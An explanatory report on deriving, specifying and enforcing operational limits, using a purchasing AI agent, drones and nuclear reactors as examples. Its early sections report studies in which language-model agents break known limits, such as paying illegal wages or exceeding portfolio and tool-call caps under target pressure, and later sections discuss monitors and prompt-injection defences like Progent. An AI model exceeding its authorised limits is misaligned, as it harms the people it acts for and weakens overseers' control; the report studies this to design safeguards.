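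The check is another call to a language model, although Feng and colleagues describe the safety guarantees as deterministic. Gemini-2.5-Flash does both the planning and the checking. It often breaks the limits when planning but catches nearly all the violations when checking, probably because the checking call only has to compare proposed values with limits, not save battery as well. For a rule like the brightness cap, a line of ordinary code could make the same comparison without error.

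A second model therefore appears to have failed in ContextCov and succeeded in PowerLens. The figure for the critic is doubtful, and the two models also had different powers. The critic could only advise the coding agent, whereas the checker in PowerLens corrects or rejects an action before the phone carries it out. If the purchasing company used a second model to review orders, it would matter a great deal whether that model could stop the payment.

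### Why agents break limits they know

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them varies.

The best evidence concerns pressure from a performance target. Ling and colleagues ran their agents for 30 periods in matched pairs, with a target that stayed fixed in one run and became harder every ten periods in the other. All eight models kept within the portfolio cap for the first ten periods. Then the target rose above what a permitted trade could earn, and on average 87.5 percent of actions in the next ten periods broke the cap. The runs with a fixed target had no violations. Since the target was the only difference between the paired runs, it must have caused the breaches.

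The wage experiment worked the same way, with a legal minimum of 2,320 yuan and a final cost target of 2,200 yuan. Five of the eight models paid illegal wages in at least some of the last ten periods, while GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 never did. So a model can keep to a limit even when it can't meet its target legally, at least in some settings.

The runs without breaches don't show that the agents were paying attention to the cap, because they could meet the target with a permitted trade. The exact wording of the prompts also matters, because an agent can disregard a limit only if someone has told it about that limit. The experiment establishes that the target caused the breaches, but not that each agent considered the cap and decided to exceed it.

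Ye and colleagues suggest that the models exceeded caps on tool calls so often because of how they were trained. Developers reward models for eventually completing a task, often after much trial and error, so models may learn to work with little regard for how many attempts they make. Researchers could test this conjecture by training otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for exceeding a cap.

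Some models also follow some limits less often as a conversation gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 mostly older models in a scripted debugging session. Early on, the model read a file with eight formatting rules, some requiring it to include something, such as an incident number, and others prohibiting something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5 but in only 33 percent at turn 16, although it included the incident number every time.

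Three of the four models for which Gamage has detailed results showed this pattern. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed nearly all the rules throughout. Failures increased with the amount of text in the conversation, not with the number of turns itself. Gamage attributes this to the added text drawing the model's attention away from the rules, but the study measured only the models' outputs. It also didn't show that operational limits fade as quickly as a ban on bullet points. If they do, a spending cap is at risk because it is a prohibition. An agent could keep putting the correct cost centre on every order long after it had stopped observing the cap, and anyone who glanced at the orders would think it was following its instructions.

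In Kruthof's study, conversation length can't have been the cause, since even the longest conversation filled only 6.3 percent of the text the model could take in. Repeating the rules restored compliance in Gamage's sessions, but in Kruthof's conversations, pausing to go over the brief again cut the rate for Qwen3-235B from 55.4 to 36.0 percent and barely changed it for Llama-3.3-70B. A reminder probably helps more when a rule has faded than when the model is responding to a competing demand. Kruthof leaves open whether the models were following the latest request, trying to please the user or trying to produce something impressive.

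Sometimes an agent knows a rule but lacks the facts to apply it. In PhantomPolicy, Wu and Gong didn't tell the agents which documents were restricted or which contacts had left the company. A checking program that had those facts classified 93 percent of the agents' records correctly, compared with 69 percent for a simpler program that looked only at the visible text. A checker with the right facts can therefore recognise most violations, but the result doesn't show that the agents would have behaved properly with the same facts, because Wu and Gong gave them only to the checker. The purchasing agent has the same difficulty if it shares a daily budget with a colleague and can't see what the colleague has spent.

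The agent may also miscalculate its spending. To keep a daily limit, it has to remember every earlier order, include tax and shipping, and know when the day began. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that language models reason less accurately about sequences of events as the events get further apart and the number of rules grows. They propose having a model identify each event and a program track the events using a formal logic for sequences. Monitors built this way reduced agents' violations when the monitors could also intervene.

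Such errors could explain many of the breached caps in CCTU, but so could Ye and colleagues' theory about training. Neither study separates the two explanations. Researchers could do so by showing half the agents a correct running count before every call. If those agents kept within the cap, poor counting was the problem, and if they still exceeded it, the correct count had not helped.

### Newer models

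The studies tested models that were recent when the research began, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the studies tested GPT-5.4, and its results show that a single compliance rate for a model would mean little.

| Limit | Breaches by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Numeric rules in separate business decisions (Ling and colleagues) | 3.5% of actions |
| Minimum wage, with a cost target below it (Ling and colleagues) | 0% of actions |
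| Portfolio cap, with a target out of reach of permitted trades (Ling and colleagues) | 100% of actions |
| Data-sharing rules, given in the prompt (Wu and Gong) | 30% of risky cases |
| Constraints in a research brief, under pressure (Kruthof) | 7.9% or 42.1% of conversations, depending on the judge |

Within most of the studies, the larger and more recent models did better than the small ones, so it is reasonable to expect some further improvement. More reasoning doesn't reliably help, though. When Ye and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason at length before acting, it exceeded the caps on particular tools less often but the cap on total calls more often. They think the extra reasoning may have led it to explore more.

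None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had opposite results in *Agent Money Benchmark*, which suggests that models of the same generation still differ widely. However, that test concerned wasteful purchases, not a spending limit.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that the problem has outlasted the models in these studies. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that the company decided not to go ahead with the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This finding isn't a breach rate, and a scope can include more than numeric limits. But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so it presumably considered the failures serious.

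### What a small breach rate adds up to

A future model that kept its limit in 99 percent of tasks would beat most of the results above, but it would still be expected to breach the limit ten times in 1,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent and the model keeps the limit in each with probability *p*, the chance of no breach in *n* tasks is *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent, that chance falls below one half after 69 tasks and is about 0.004 percent after 1,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004).

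| Limit kept per task | Clean record over 10 tasks | Over 100 tasks | Over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies when a language model does the checking. In PowerLens, 0.59 percent of actions still violated a limit. At that rate, 1,000 actions would contain about six violations, and if violations were independent, the chance of having none would be about 0.3 percent. Six violations hardly matter when they only affect a phone's brightness, but if they were payments, the company would want to know how large each one could be.

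A company that wanted a 95 percent chance of no breaches over 1,000 tasks would need an agent that broke the limit no more than once in about 19,500 tasks. To show this with 95 percent confidence, it would need about 58,000 independent tests without a breach. Ling and colleagues ran each model through their 828 cases three times, for a total of about 2,500 tests per model. Even a much better model would therefore be hard to certify from its behaviour alone.

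The 99 percent figure can also mislead because real tasks are rarely independent. In the portfolio experiment, most models went from never violating the limit to violating it almost every time as soon as the target moved out of reach. A purchasing agent might behave similarly. Over 1,000 working days, the office might need more than $2,000 of supplies on only ten, and the agent might overspend on all ten. It would have kept the limit on 99 percent of days, but only because it had no need to exceed it on those days.

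## Choosing what to measure and setting the value

An enforced limit holds a system to a number, and somebody has to choose that number. A payment service could enforce a limit of $20,000 a day without a single failure, and the company could still lose more than it can afford. Deriving a limit from the harm it should prevent takes six steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Find a quantity that rises before the harm occurs.
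3. Confirm that the system can measure this quantity in time to act on it.
4. Find the value at which the harm begins.
5. Subtract a margin for measurement errors and for whatever can still happen before the system has stopped.
6. Have someone with the necessary authority accept the risk that remains.

### Proxy quantities

A system can seldom enforce a limit on the harm itself, so the limit usually applies to a proxy, a quantity that is easier or quicker to measure than the harm and that changes before the harm occurs. For example, a drone operator who wants to avoid injuring people beyond the edge of a field limits the drone's position, because a count of injuries would come too late to stop the drone.

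A proxy fails when the harm can grow while the proxy stays within its limit. For example, Fastly's cap of 500 requests a minute allows 720,000 requests a day, which cost $7,200 at one cent each and $144,000 at 20 cents each. The cap limits the total cost only if the price per request is also limited.

The purchasing agent's $500 limit per order doesn't limit its total spending, since 100 orders of $499 cost $49,900. Adding a cap of four orders a day would limit spending to $2,000 a day without requiring a running total. But it would block a fifth order even if the first four cost only $20 each. The company is better off limiting total daily spending directly if the payment service can keep the total up to date.

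To test a proxy, a team can look for cases in which the quantity stays within its limit and the harm happens anyway. If the agent buys $300 of toner that fits none of the office's printers, it wastes the money without breaching either limit. The daily total caps how much the agent can waste, but preventing waste altogether would require a different check, such as a list of approved products.

### The two-level limit in US reactors

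The licence of a US nuclear reactor includes technical specifications, which set the limits within which the reactor must operate. The federal regulation on their content, available as eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, provides for two levels of limit:

- A safety limit is a bound on an important process variable, such as pressure. It protects the physical barriers that keep radioactivity from escaping.
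- A limiting safety system setting is the value at which an automatic device acts. If the variable has a safety limit, the device must correct the problem before the variable exceeds that limit.

If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), review the cause and wait for the NRC's permission to restart. The consequences are more serious than for reaching the earlier setting, at which automatic protection is needed, because exceeding the safety limit means that this protection failed or came too late.

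The NRC's *Completion Times*, part of the model specifications for Westinghouse reactors, contains example values that each plant replaces with its own. In these examples, coolant pressure has a safety limit of 2,735 pounds per square inch (psi), and the reactor shuts down automatically at 2,385 psi, 350 psi below the limit.

The two levels can also use different quantities. The same specifications require the temperature at the centre of the fuel to stay below 5,080°F, a limit that falls as the fuel is used up. None of the automatic shutdowns they list acts on that temperature. They act on proxies such as the neutron flux and the coolant's temperature and pressure, so engineers have to calculate how far each of these can go before the fuel gets too hot.

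These calculations are part of the plant's safety analysis, which also supplies the limits' values. In an example from an NRC training text, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psi, so the specifications impose a limit of 1,325 psi. Anyone who wants to raise the limit later must therefore redo the analysis or show that it still holds at the higher value.

### Sizing the margin

The margin in a reactor has to allow for pressure that can keep rising after the shutdown begins, and for an instrument that may read lower than the true pressure and so delay the shutdown. In the safety analysis, engineers assume that protection starts at a certain pressure, called the analytical limit, and calculate how much further the pressure could rise. They then place the shutdown setting far enough below the analytical limit to allow for the instrument's error.

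The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a method from the International Society of Automation, a standards body, for sizing this allowance. For each random source of error, engineers estimate a range that covers the error with 95 percent probability, and they need enough data to have 95 percent confidence in that range. If they have too little data, they must use a bounding estimate and document the basis for it.

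The total error estimate also depends on how engineers combine individual errors. Suppose a manufacturer states that an instrument's reading may shift by 0.25 percent of its range every six months, and the plant recalibrates it every 24 months. Four shifts in the same direction add up to 1 percent. If the shifts are independent, engineers can instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, √(4 × 0.25²), which is 0.5 percent. The NRC guide mentions discussions about which method to use. Adding the shifts is safer unless the plant's calibration records show that they are independent.

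Nuclear plants have made simpler mistakes too. ISA (2000) describes cases in which the setting was equal to the limit, leaving no apparent margin. According to the NRC's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation*, settings that had shifted beyond their limits accounted for 10 percent of plants' event reports from 1976 to 1978, or an average of 258 a year. The NRC's *Evaluation of Instrument Setpoints During Modifications* (1989) reports calculations that allowed for 12 months of shift in instruments that the plant checked only every 18 months, so the allowance covered two-thirds of the shift if the shift was steady.

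### The boundary of a drone's flight area

The same kinds of allowance apply to a drone that must not leave a field. It has to start braking at a distance *d* from the boundary, where

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*

Here *v* is the drone's speed towards the boundary, *t* is the delay before it starts to brake, *a* is its deceleration and *e* is the error in its position. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the drone travels 7.5 m before it brakes and 37.5 m while braking. A position error of 5 m brings the buffer to 50 m.

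Each term needs its own measurement, and an error in any of them can carry the drone over the boundary.

| Term | Assumed value | How to measure it | Possible true value | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, *v* | 15 m/s | Speed over the ground at full power, with the strongest permitted tailwind | 18 m/s | 68 m |
| Delay, *t* | 0.5 s | Longest time in the logs from a position reading to the start of braking | 1.5 s | 65 m |
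| Braking, *a* | 3 m/s² | Weakest result in test stops with a full load and a tailwind | 2 m/s² | 69 m |
| Position error, *e* | 5 m | Reported position compared with surveyed points, plus the map's error | 10 m | 55 m |

Speed needs particular care because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a 20 percent higher speed requires a 36 percent longer buffer. If all four assumptions were wrong by the amounts in the table, the drone would need a 118 m buffer and could end up 68 m outside the field.

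The formula also leaves out the possibility that the drone is still accelerating during the delay. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) proves that a car's safety controller can always stop the car before a critical position. To account for acceleration between checks, it includes the normal controller's maximum acceleration as a parameter, along with the available braking and the interval between checks. If the drone can exceed 15 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay, it needs about 55 m.

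Aviation authorities use similar calculations. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a commercial tool based on a guide by the German aviation authority, adds reaction distance, braking distance and three position errors. It calculates deceleration from the drone's tilt angle, and 17 degrees gives the 3 m/s² in the example. An aeroplane-like drone cannot stop in the air, so its turn radius matters instead, according to *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, guidance from the British regulator, the CAA.

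A drone can no longer brake if its motors fail, so *SORA risk assessment*, from the Finnish authority Traficom, requires a separate ground risk buffer beyond the flight area. The buffer must usually be at least as wide as the drone's flying height, so a drone flying at 100 m needs a buffer of at least 100 m.

### The purchasing agent's daily limit

For the purchasing agent, the harm is money spent on goods that the company doesn't want and can't return. The payment service can measure the day's total spending, which rises before the loss becomes intolerable. The finance director assumes the worst case, in which every purchase is a mistake, and decides that the company can tolerate losing $2,500 in a day.

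The margin depends on how the payment service keeps the total. Suppose it adds an order only when the payment is complete, so one order of up to $500 may be in progress and missing from the total. The limit must then be $2,500 − $500 = $2,000. The service approves a new order only if it brings the recorded total to $2,000 or less, so the order in progress can raise the true total to at most $2,500. If more than one order can be missing from the total, the deduction must be larger.

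The $500 corresponds to the distance the drone covers before it starts to brake. Nothing corresponds to the braking distance itself, because declining a payment takes effect at once, but the measured spending can still be wrong. If tips and late fees could add 5 percent to every order, the company would have to lower the limit to about $1,880 to keep the true total within $2,500.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the problem within a day. If the finance department reviews purchases only once a week, a faulty agent could spend $2,000 a day, or $14,000 between reviews. The company would then also need a weekly limit, which it could derive in the same way from the loss it can tolerate between reviews.

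### Fixed values and values that change with conditions

A fixed value has to suit the worst conditions in which the system may operate, so it is stricter than necessary the rest of the time. In a square field with sides of 200 m, a 50 m buffer leaves only the middle quarter for flying at full speed. But the drone could safely use more of the field if its speed limit depended on its distance from the boundary. Solving the buffer formula for speed gives

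*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a*(*d* − *e*)) − *at*

At 50 m from the boundary, the drone may fly at 15 m/s, and at 20 m it may fly at about 8 m/s.

Garikapati, Liu and Huo (2024), in *Systematic Selective Limits Application Using Decision-Making Engines to Enhance Safety*, criticise the usual practice of fixing limits in a product's firmware for its whole life. They propose four sets of limits for automated vehicles and a program that selects one according to the driving conditions, with driving in rain as their example. This makes the selecting program part of the safety system, because it could apply the wrong limits if it mistook heavy rain for drizzle. They leave comparing selecting programs to future work.

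The University of York publishes guidance on applying a similar idea to areas. *Dynamic risk management using geofences*, by Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, describes boundaries for driverless haulers in a quarry. Some stay fixed around places such as the loading point, which only one hauler may enter at a time. Others apply only at certain times or under certain conditions, or move with a vehicle. A hauler slows down or stops when an obstacle is in its yellow range, and its red range is its emergency stopping distance. If a hauler's brakes fail, the system blocks the area nearby and orders other haulers in its path to drive away. Javed and colleagues tested these boundaries in a simulation of the quarry and had to make many trade-offs to reach reasonable values.

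A limit may also need to change because the system itself has changed. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless shuttle that loses its long-range sensors. It may continue to a safe place, but only at a low maximum speed. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) calls for continuous assessment of both the risk in the current situation and the system's own capabilities.

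*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) compares two ways of estimating how strongly an aircraft can accelerate. A fixed worst-case estimate is safe but sacrifices performance, whereas an estimate updated in flight can permit a considerably higher speed limit. According to the paper, the high reliability no longer holds in extreme combinations of circumstances.

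Each condition that affects the value has to be measured, and that measurement can be wrong. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety threshold for simulated driving that adapts to simple proxies such as traffic density. If such a system underestimated the traffic, it could loosen the threshold when it should tighten it. The paper warns that a poorly specified threshold could cause harm and that the mechanism could lead to unjustified confidence.

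A short formula avoids some of this difficulty because people can check it by hand. *How to apply for an operational authorization based on SORA*, from the Swiss aviation authority FOCA, limits how far a drone may fly from a pilot who controls it by sight. For a multicopter *w* metres wide, the limit in metres is the smaller of 327*w* + 20 and 0.3 times the ground visibility, with visibility capped at 5 km. A drone 1 m wide may fly 347 m away in clear weather but only 240 m away when visibility falls to 800 m. Under the NRC's model specifications, a reactor similarly uses a fixed formula to recalculate one of its shutdown values as the coolant's temperature and pressure change.

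A changing value can also have a fixed ceiling. The same specifications normally allow seven days to repair certain safety equipment. Some plants may calculate a longer period from the current risk, but it can never exceed 30 days. The purchasing company could similarly lower the agent's limit to $500 at weekends, when nobody reviews the purchases, and never let it exceed $2,000. If the program then got the day wrong, it would either delay some weekday orders or let the agent spend up to the normal weekday limit at a weekend.

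### Tight and loose limits

Even a carefully derived limit will sometimes stop a harmless action. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a monitor for self-driving cars, describes such trade-offs as inevitable in a complex system. Its monitor may intervene when the car's plan is safe but the software has failed to prove it. That is usually acceptable, but the paper says it becomes a problem when the intervention is itself risky, as hard braking in dense traffic can be. If a spending limit is too tight, employees who keep seeing necessary orders declined may start paying for them with another card, where the limit doesn't apply.

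A loose limit avoids this trouble but may not trigger when something goes wrong. Citigroup, for instance, cut one of its hard limits on trades from $2 billion to $250 million.

The company can test several candidate limits against last year's orders and count the necessary purchases each would have blocked. This shows how low the limit can go without disrupting the office, while the tolerable loss determines how high it can go. If the office regularly needs $2,300 a day, the $2,000 limit is too low, but simply raising it to $2,300 would expose the company to a loss of $2,800.

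Reducing the margin can resolve this conflict. If the payment service counted each order upon approval, the total would include every approved order, and the company could raise the limit to $2,500 without increasing its maximum loss. The drone's operator can likewise gain space by shortening the delay or improving the position data. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a more advanced approach that lets an aircraft fly close to its limits. In test flights of an F-16 fighter jet, a program enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and area. It left the pilot in control when that was safe and otherwise changed the pilot's commands as little as possible.

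Any value that lets the system work leaves some risk, and no calculation can determine how much is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues treat "sufficiently safe" as a judgement that involves the law, ethics and the people affected. They cite a British consultation on self-driving cars in which none of the three standards offered, including "as safe as a competent and careful driver", won a majority.

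Someone with the authority to make the decision therefore has to make it. A company applying to run a reactor proposes technical specifications and summarises the reasons for them, but under the eCFR text the NRC may add other specifications it finds appropriate. In the purchasing company, an engineer can measure how many orders may be in progress and calculate the margin. The finance director has to set the $2,500, because an engineer who raised it to reduce complaints would be accepting a larger loss on the company's behalf.

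## Writing the limit so that a program can check it

Once the finance director has chosen $2,000, someone has to write the limit as a predicate, a condition that is either true or false for every possible order. The phrase "at most $2,000 a day" leaves several questions open.

### The daily limit as a predicate

The company might answer them like this:

| Question | Choice | What another choice could do |
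|---|---|---|
| Currency | US cents, at the exchange rate when the payment service approves the order | A €450 order costs $495 at a rate of 1.10 and $504 at 1.12, so a stale rate could let it past the $500 order limit |
| Tax and shipping | Included | Five $390 orders come to $1,950 before a 10 percent tax and $2,145 after it |
| Refunds | Don't lower the total | A $400 refund for last week's chair would let the agent spend $2,400 today |
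| Committed or settled amounts | Count an order on approval, and add any extra the merchant collects later | The agent could place many orders before the first merchant collects |
| Whose orders | All orders on any card or account the agent can use | A second card would bring a second $2,000 |
| Declined orders | Don't count | A few failed attempts would use up the budget |
| Missing data | Decline the order | A failed lookup that returns zero would make every day look unspent |

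Counting orders on approval would let the company raise the limit, but here it keeps the $2,000 and the wider margin.

If *a* is the amount of the new order in cents and *S* is the total already committed, the payment service approves the order only when all of these conditions hold:

- *a* and *S* are both present
- *a* > 0
- *a* ≤ 50,000
- *S* + *a* ≤ 200,000

The second condition looks superfluous, but an order for −$500 would otherwise pass and make room for another $500 of spending.

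It also matters that the predicate describes the orders to approve rather than the ones to decline. Declining when *S* + *a* > 200,000 is equivalent to approving only when *S* + *a* ≤ 200,000, provided *S* is known. But in many programming languages, any comparison with a missing number is false, so while *S* is missing, a program using the first rule approves every order and one using the second declines them all.

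The check also needs enough facts to tell a permitted order from a forbidden one. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that no monitor can judge two situations correctly if they call for different verdicts but give it the same information. In the paper's experiment, the rule let an agent send a report about an incident only after someone had approved that incident. With all the relevant facts, the monitors blocked six improper reports and allowed two proper ones. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier, an approval for one incident also counted for another, and an improper report went out. When he withheld the approvals, the monitors blocked both proper reports.

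### Calendar days and rolling windows

The finance director was prepared to lose at most $2,500 in a day, but a check that resets at midnight doesn't enforce that limit. Suppose the agent places four $500 orders at 11:59 p.m. and four more at 12:01 a.m. Each calendar day's total is $2,000, so the check approves all eight, and the agent spends $4,000 in two minutes. Using the company's own time zone changes when this can happen but doesn't prevent it.

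With a rolling window, *S* is the sum of all orders that the payment service approved in the 24 hours before the new one. At 12:01 a.m. that sum is $2,000, so the service declines further orders until 11:59 p.m., when the first four orders drop out of the window.

A rolling window is more work, because the service has to store the time and amount of every order, not just one total. It may also confuse employees, because an agent that spends $2,000 on Monday afternoon can't buy anything on Tuesday morning, although Tuesday's report shows no spending. Nor does a rolling window guarantee that every calendar day stays within $2,000. On the 25-hour day when the clocks go back, the agent could spend $2,000 just after midnight and another $2,000 on the same date, 24 hours later. A company that reports by date and also wants to prevent the midnight problem can apply both windows.

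Some windows count events instead of hours. One of Ferrando's monitors requires an approval within the last six steps it has received. If an engineer stops sending it routine diagnostic steps to save computing time, those six steps span a longer period and an older approval may pass, which changes the limit even though the rule stays the same. A window measured in clock time avoids this problem.

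Ferrando also separates attempts from completed actions. If a rule forbids the agent to request an order above the limit, a single such request permanently violates the rule, even if the request is declined. A monitor that blocks on any violation will then reject every later order. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would solve this but could also erase the spending total. It is better to check each new order against the orders already approved and record attempts in a separate log.

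### Temporal logic and its numerical score

Some limits concern the order of events, such as a rule that the agent may not buy from a supplier until a manager has approved it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such rules exactly. It works on statements that are true or false at each step and adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). Alamdari and colleagues write "always stop at red lights" as □(red_light → stop). In their tests, LTL monitors detected violations at least as well as much larger language models used alone, although the monitors relied on only a small model to label the events.

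The supplier rule could become ¬order U approved, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". But in LTL's standard definition, "until" also requires the approval to come eventually. An agent that never gets approval and never orders would violate the formula, even though it obeyed the original rule.

LTL has no numbers or clock, so a separate program must decide whether a statement such as "over the limit" is true. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on quantities that change over time, such as speed, and its operators can include time intervals. The formula □[0,60] (*v* ≤ 25) requires the speed *v* to stay at or below 25 m/s for the next 60 seconds.

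STL also gives a numerical score, called robustness, for how well a run keeps the rule. At each moment, the score for *v* ≤ 25 is the distance to the limit, 25 − *v*. The score for "always *v* ≤ 25" is the smallest of these distances.

| Reading | Speed | Distance to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 m/s | 3 |
| 2 | 24 m/s | 1 |
| 3 | 26 m/s | −1 |

The run's score is −1. A positive score means the readings kept the rule, and a negative one means they broke it. After two readings, the score had fallen from 3 to 1 but was still positive, so a monitor could have warned before the breach.

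For "eventually", the score is the largest value. Suppose a drone must slow to below 1 m/s within five seconds of reaching its buffer. If it brakes from 15 m/s at 3 m/s², it stops after exactly five seconds, so the largest value of 1 − *v* is 1 and the drone has kept the rule.

The score has three weaknesses. It depends only on the worst moment, so a car that briefly reaches 26 m/s gets the same −1 as one that drives at 26 m/s for an hour. It also misses whatever happens between readings. If a car can accelerate and brake at 3 m/s² and the readings are one second apart, its speed could reach 25.5 m/s between two readings of 24 m/s, and the score would still be 1. Finally, when a rule combines several quantities, the score compares numbers in different units, such as $300 of remaining budget and a speed 1 m/s below the limit, unless someone scales them first.

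### Languages for driving conditions and permissions

Engineers who describe an ODD need agreed names for its conditions as well as a way to combine them. ISO 34503, an international standard, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as road type), environment (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). ASAM OpenODD, from a standards body for the vehicle industry, aims to put such descriptions into a form that programs can exchange and process. In a simplified notation, the earlier example of a car that must slow down in heavy rain would look like this:

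```
INCLUDE road_type = motorway
INCLUDE speed <= 130 km/h
IF rainfall > 7.6 mm/h THEN speed <= 80 km/h
```

The third line makes the speed limit depend on the rain and replaces "heavy rain" with a value that a sensor can report. The description still needs a rule for whether the car may drive in conditions that it doesn't mention, such as snow.

For software, general policy languages express who may do what. Cedar, developed by Amazon Web Services, has rules that permit or forbid an action:

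```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"placeOrder",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= 50000 &&
  context.spent24h + context.amount <= 200000
};
```

Rego, the language of a program called Open Policy Agent, expresses the same limits as a set of conditions that must all hold:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.amount > 0
  input.amount <= 50000
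  input.spent24h + input.amount <= 200000
}
```

Both versions reject an order unless a rule allows it. Neither adds up the spending, so the payment service has to supply the 24-hour total with every request, and a wrong total leads to a wrong decision.

Authors also need to know how the two languages treat errors. Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error, for instance because the total is missing. If it ignores the permit rule above, it refuses the order. But if the company had written a general permission to order and a separate rule forbidding totals above $2,000, ignoring the second rule would let the order through.

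### Rule languages for AI agents

Two research projects have designed languages for rules about the tools an AI agent calls, for instance to run code or place an order.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from a trigger, one or more predicates and an enforcement. The trigger is an event such as an attempted purchase. If all the predicates are true at that moment, the system applies the enforcement. The purchasing agent's daily limit could look like this:

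```
rule @daily_limit
trigger PlaceOrder
check exceeds_daily_limit
enforce stop
end
```

The enforcement can also ask a user to decide, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a preset action. The rule is short because the predicate exceeds_daily_limit does all the arithmetic, and someone has to write that predicate as an ordinary program. Since the rule lists what to stop, any action that no rule covers goes ahead, so the predicate must return true when the total is missing.

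Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a simulated robot or drive a car. They wrote the first set of rules by hand, from descriptions of the risks in the tests. The robot agent completed up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category before the rules were added, and none afterward. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. With the rules, the driving agent obeyed the traffic laws in all eight scenarios. The rules targeted known risks, so the results show that the language can express such limits, but not how the rules would handle a hazard nobody had listed.

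Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90 percent of unsafe code executions, but in their detailed results the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79 percent. The share rises to 91 percent if two categories are left out, in which the agent's programs did not contain the fault that the instructions had asked for. The researchers also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The predicates took about three milliseconds to evaluate, so speed is no reason to leave them out.

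Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, take the opposite default and block every tool call that no rule allows. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, and rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it. The $500 order limit fits on one line:

```
allow place_order when { 0 < amount and amount <= 50000 }
```

The daily limit is harder to express, because the conditions can refer only to the inputs of the current call and the language has no addition. One solution is to lower the maximum in the rule as the agent spends. When the agent has $100 left for the day, the maximum would be 10,000 cents.

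In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates while the agent works. For each update, a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula) checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If it does, the update needs approval. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. For example, Progent would lower the maximum to $100 at once but would need approval to raise it again the next day. A planted instruction therefore cannot expand the agent's permissions without approval, however persuasive it is.

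The main tests measured protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. When GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a test with tasks such as banking and travel booking, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another test. Agents running on other models also resisted more attacks on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share that succeeded fell from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

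In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step did not contribute to the low attack rates, which come from the policies the model wrote. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so such a review need not take much time.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users can approve the wrong change, and they exclude attacks that stay within the permitted actions. If an advertisement misled the purchasing agent into choosing a bad $480 chair, the order would still satisfy the rule above.

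### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are precise enough for a program to check but impossible for it to enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

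Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose breach happens at a definite moment and which nothing later can repair. If σ is a complete run and *P* is the set of permitted runs, then

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is a step *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ

Here σ[..*i*] is the run up to step *i*. Every forbidden run must therefore contain a beginning that no continuation can make acceptable.

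The proof follows from the information available to the monitor. The monitor has access to only a single run, so the rule has to judge each run on its own. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a breach that a later step might correct. It also has to reject a forbidden run after a finite time, so there must be a step at which the run breaks the rule.

| Rule for the purchasing agent | Enforceable by stopping? | Reason |
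|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $2,000 in any 24 hours | Yes | The order that exceeds the total is the breach |
| Keep average daily spending at $1,500, with no end date | No | Cheaper days can later offset an expensive one |
| Pay every valid invoice eventually | No | The agent could always still pay |
| Don't let gifts influence the choice of supplier | No | The monitor would have to know what the agent would have chosen without the gifts |

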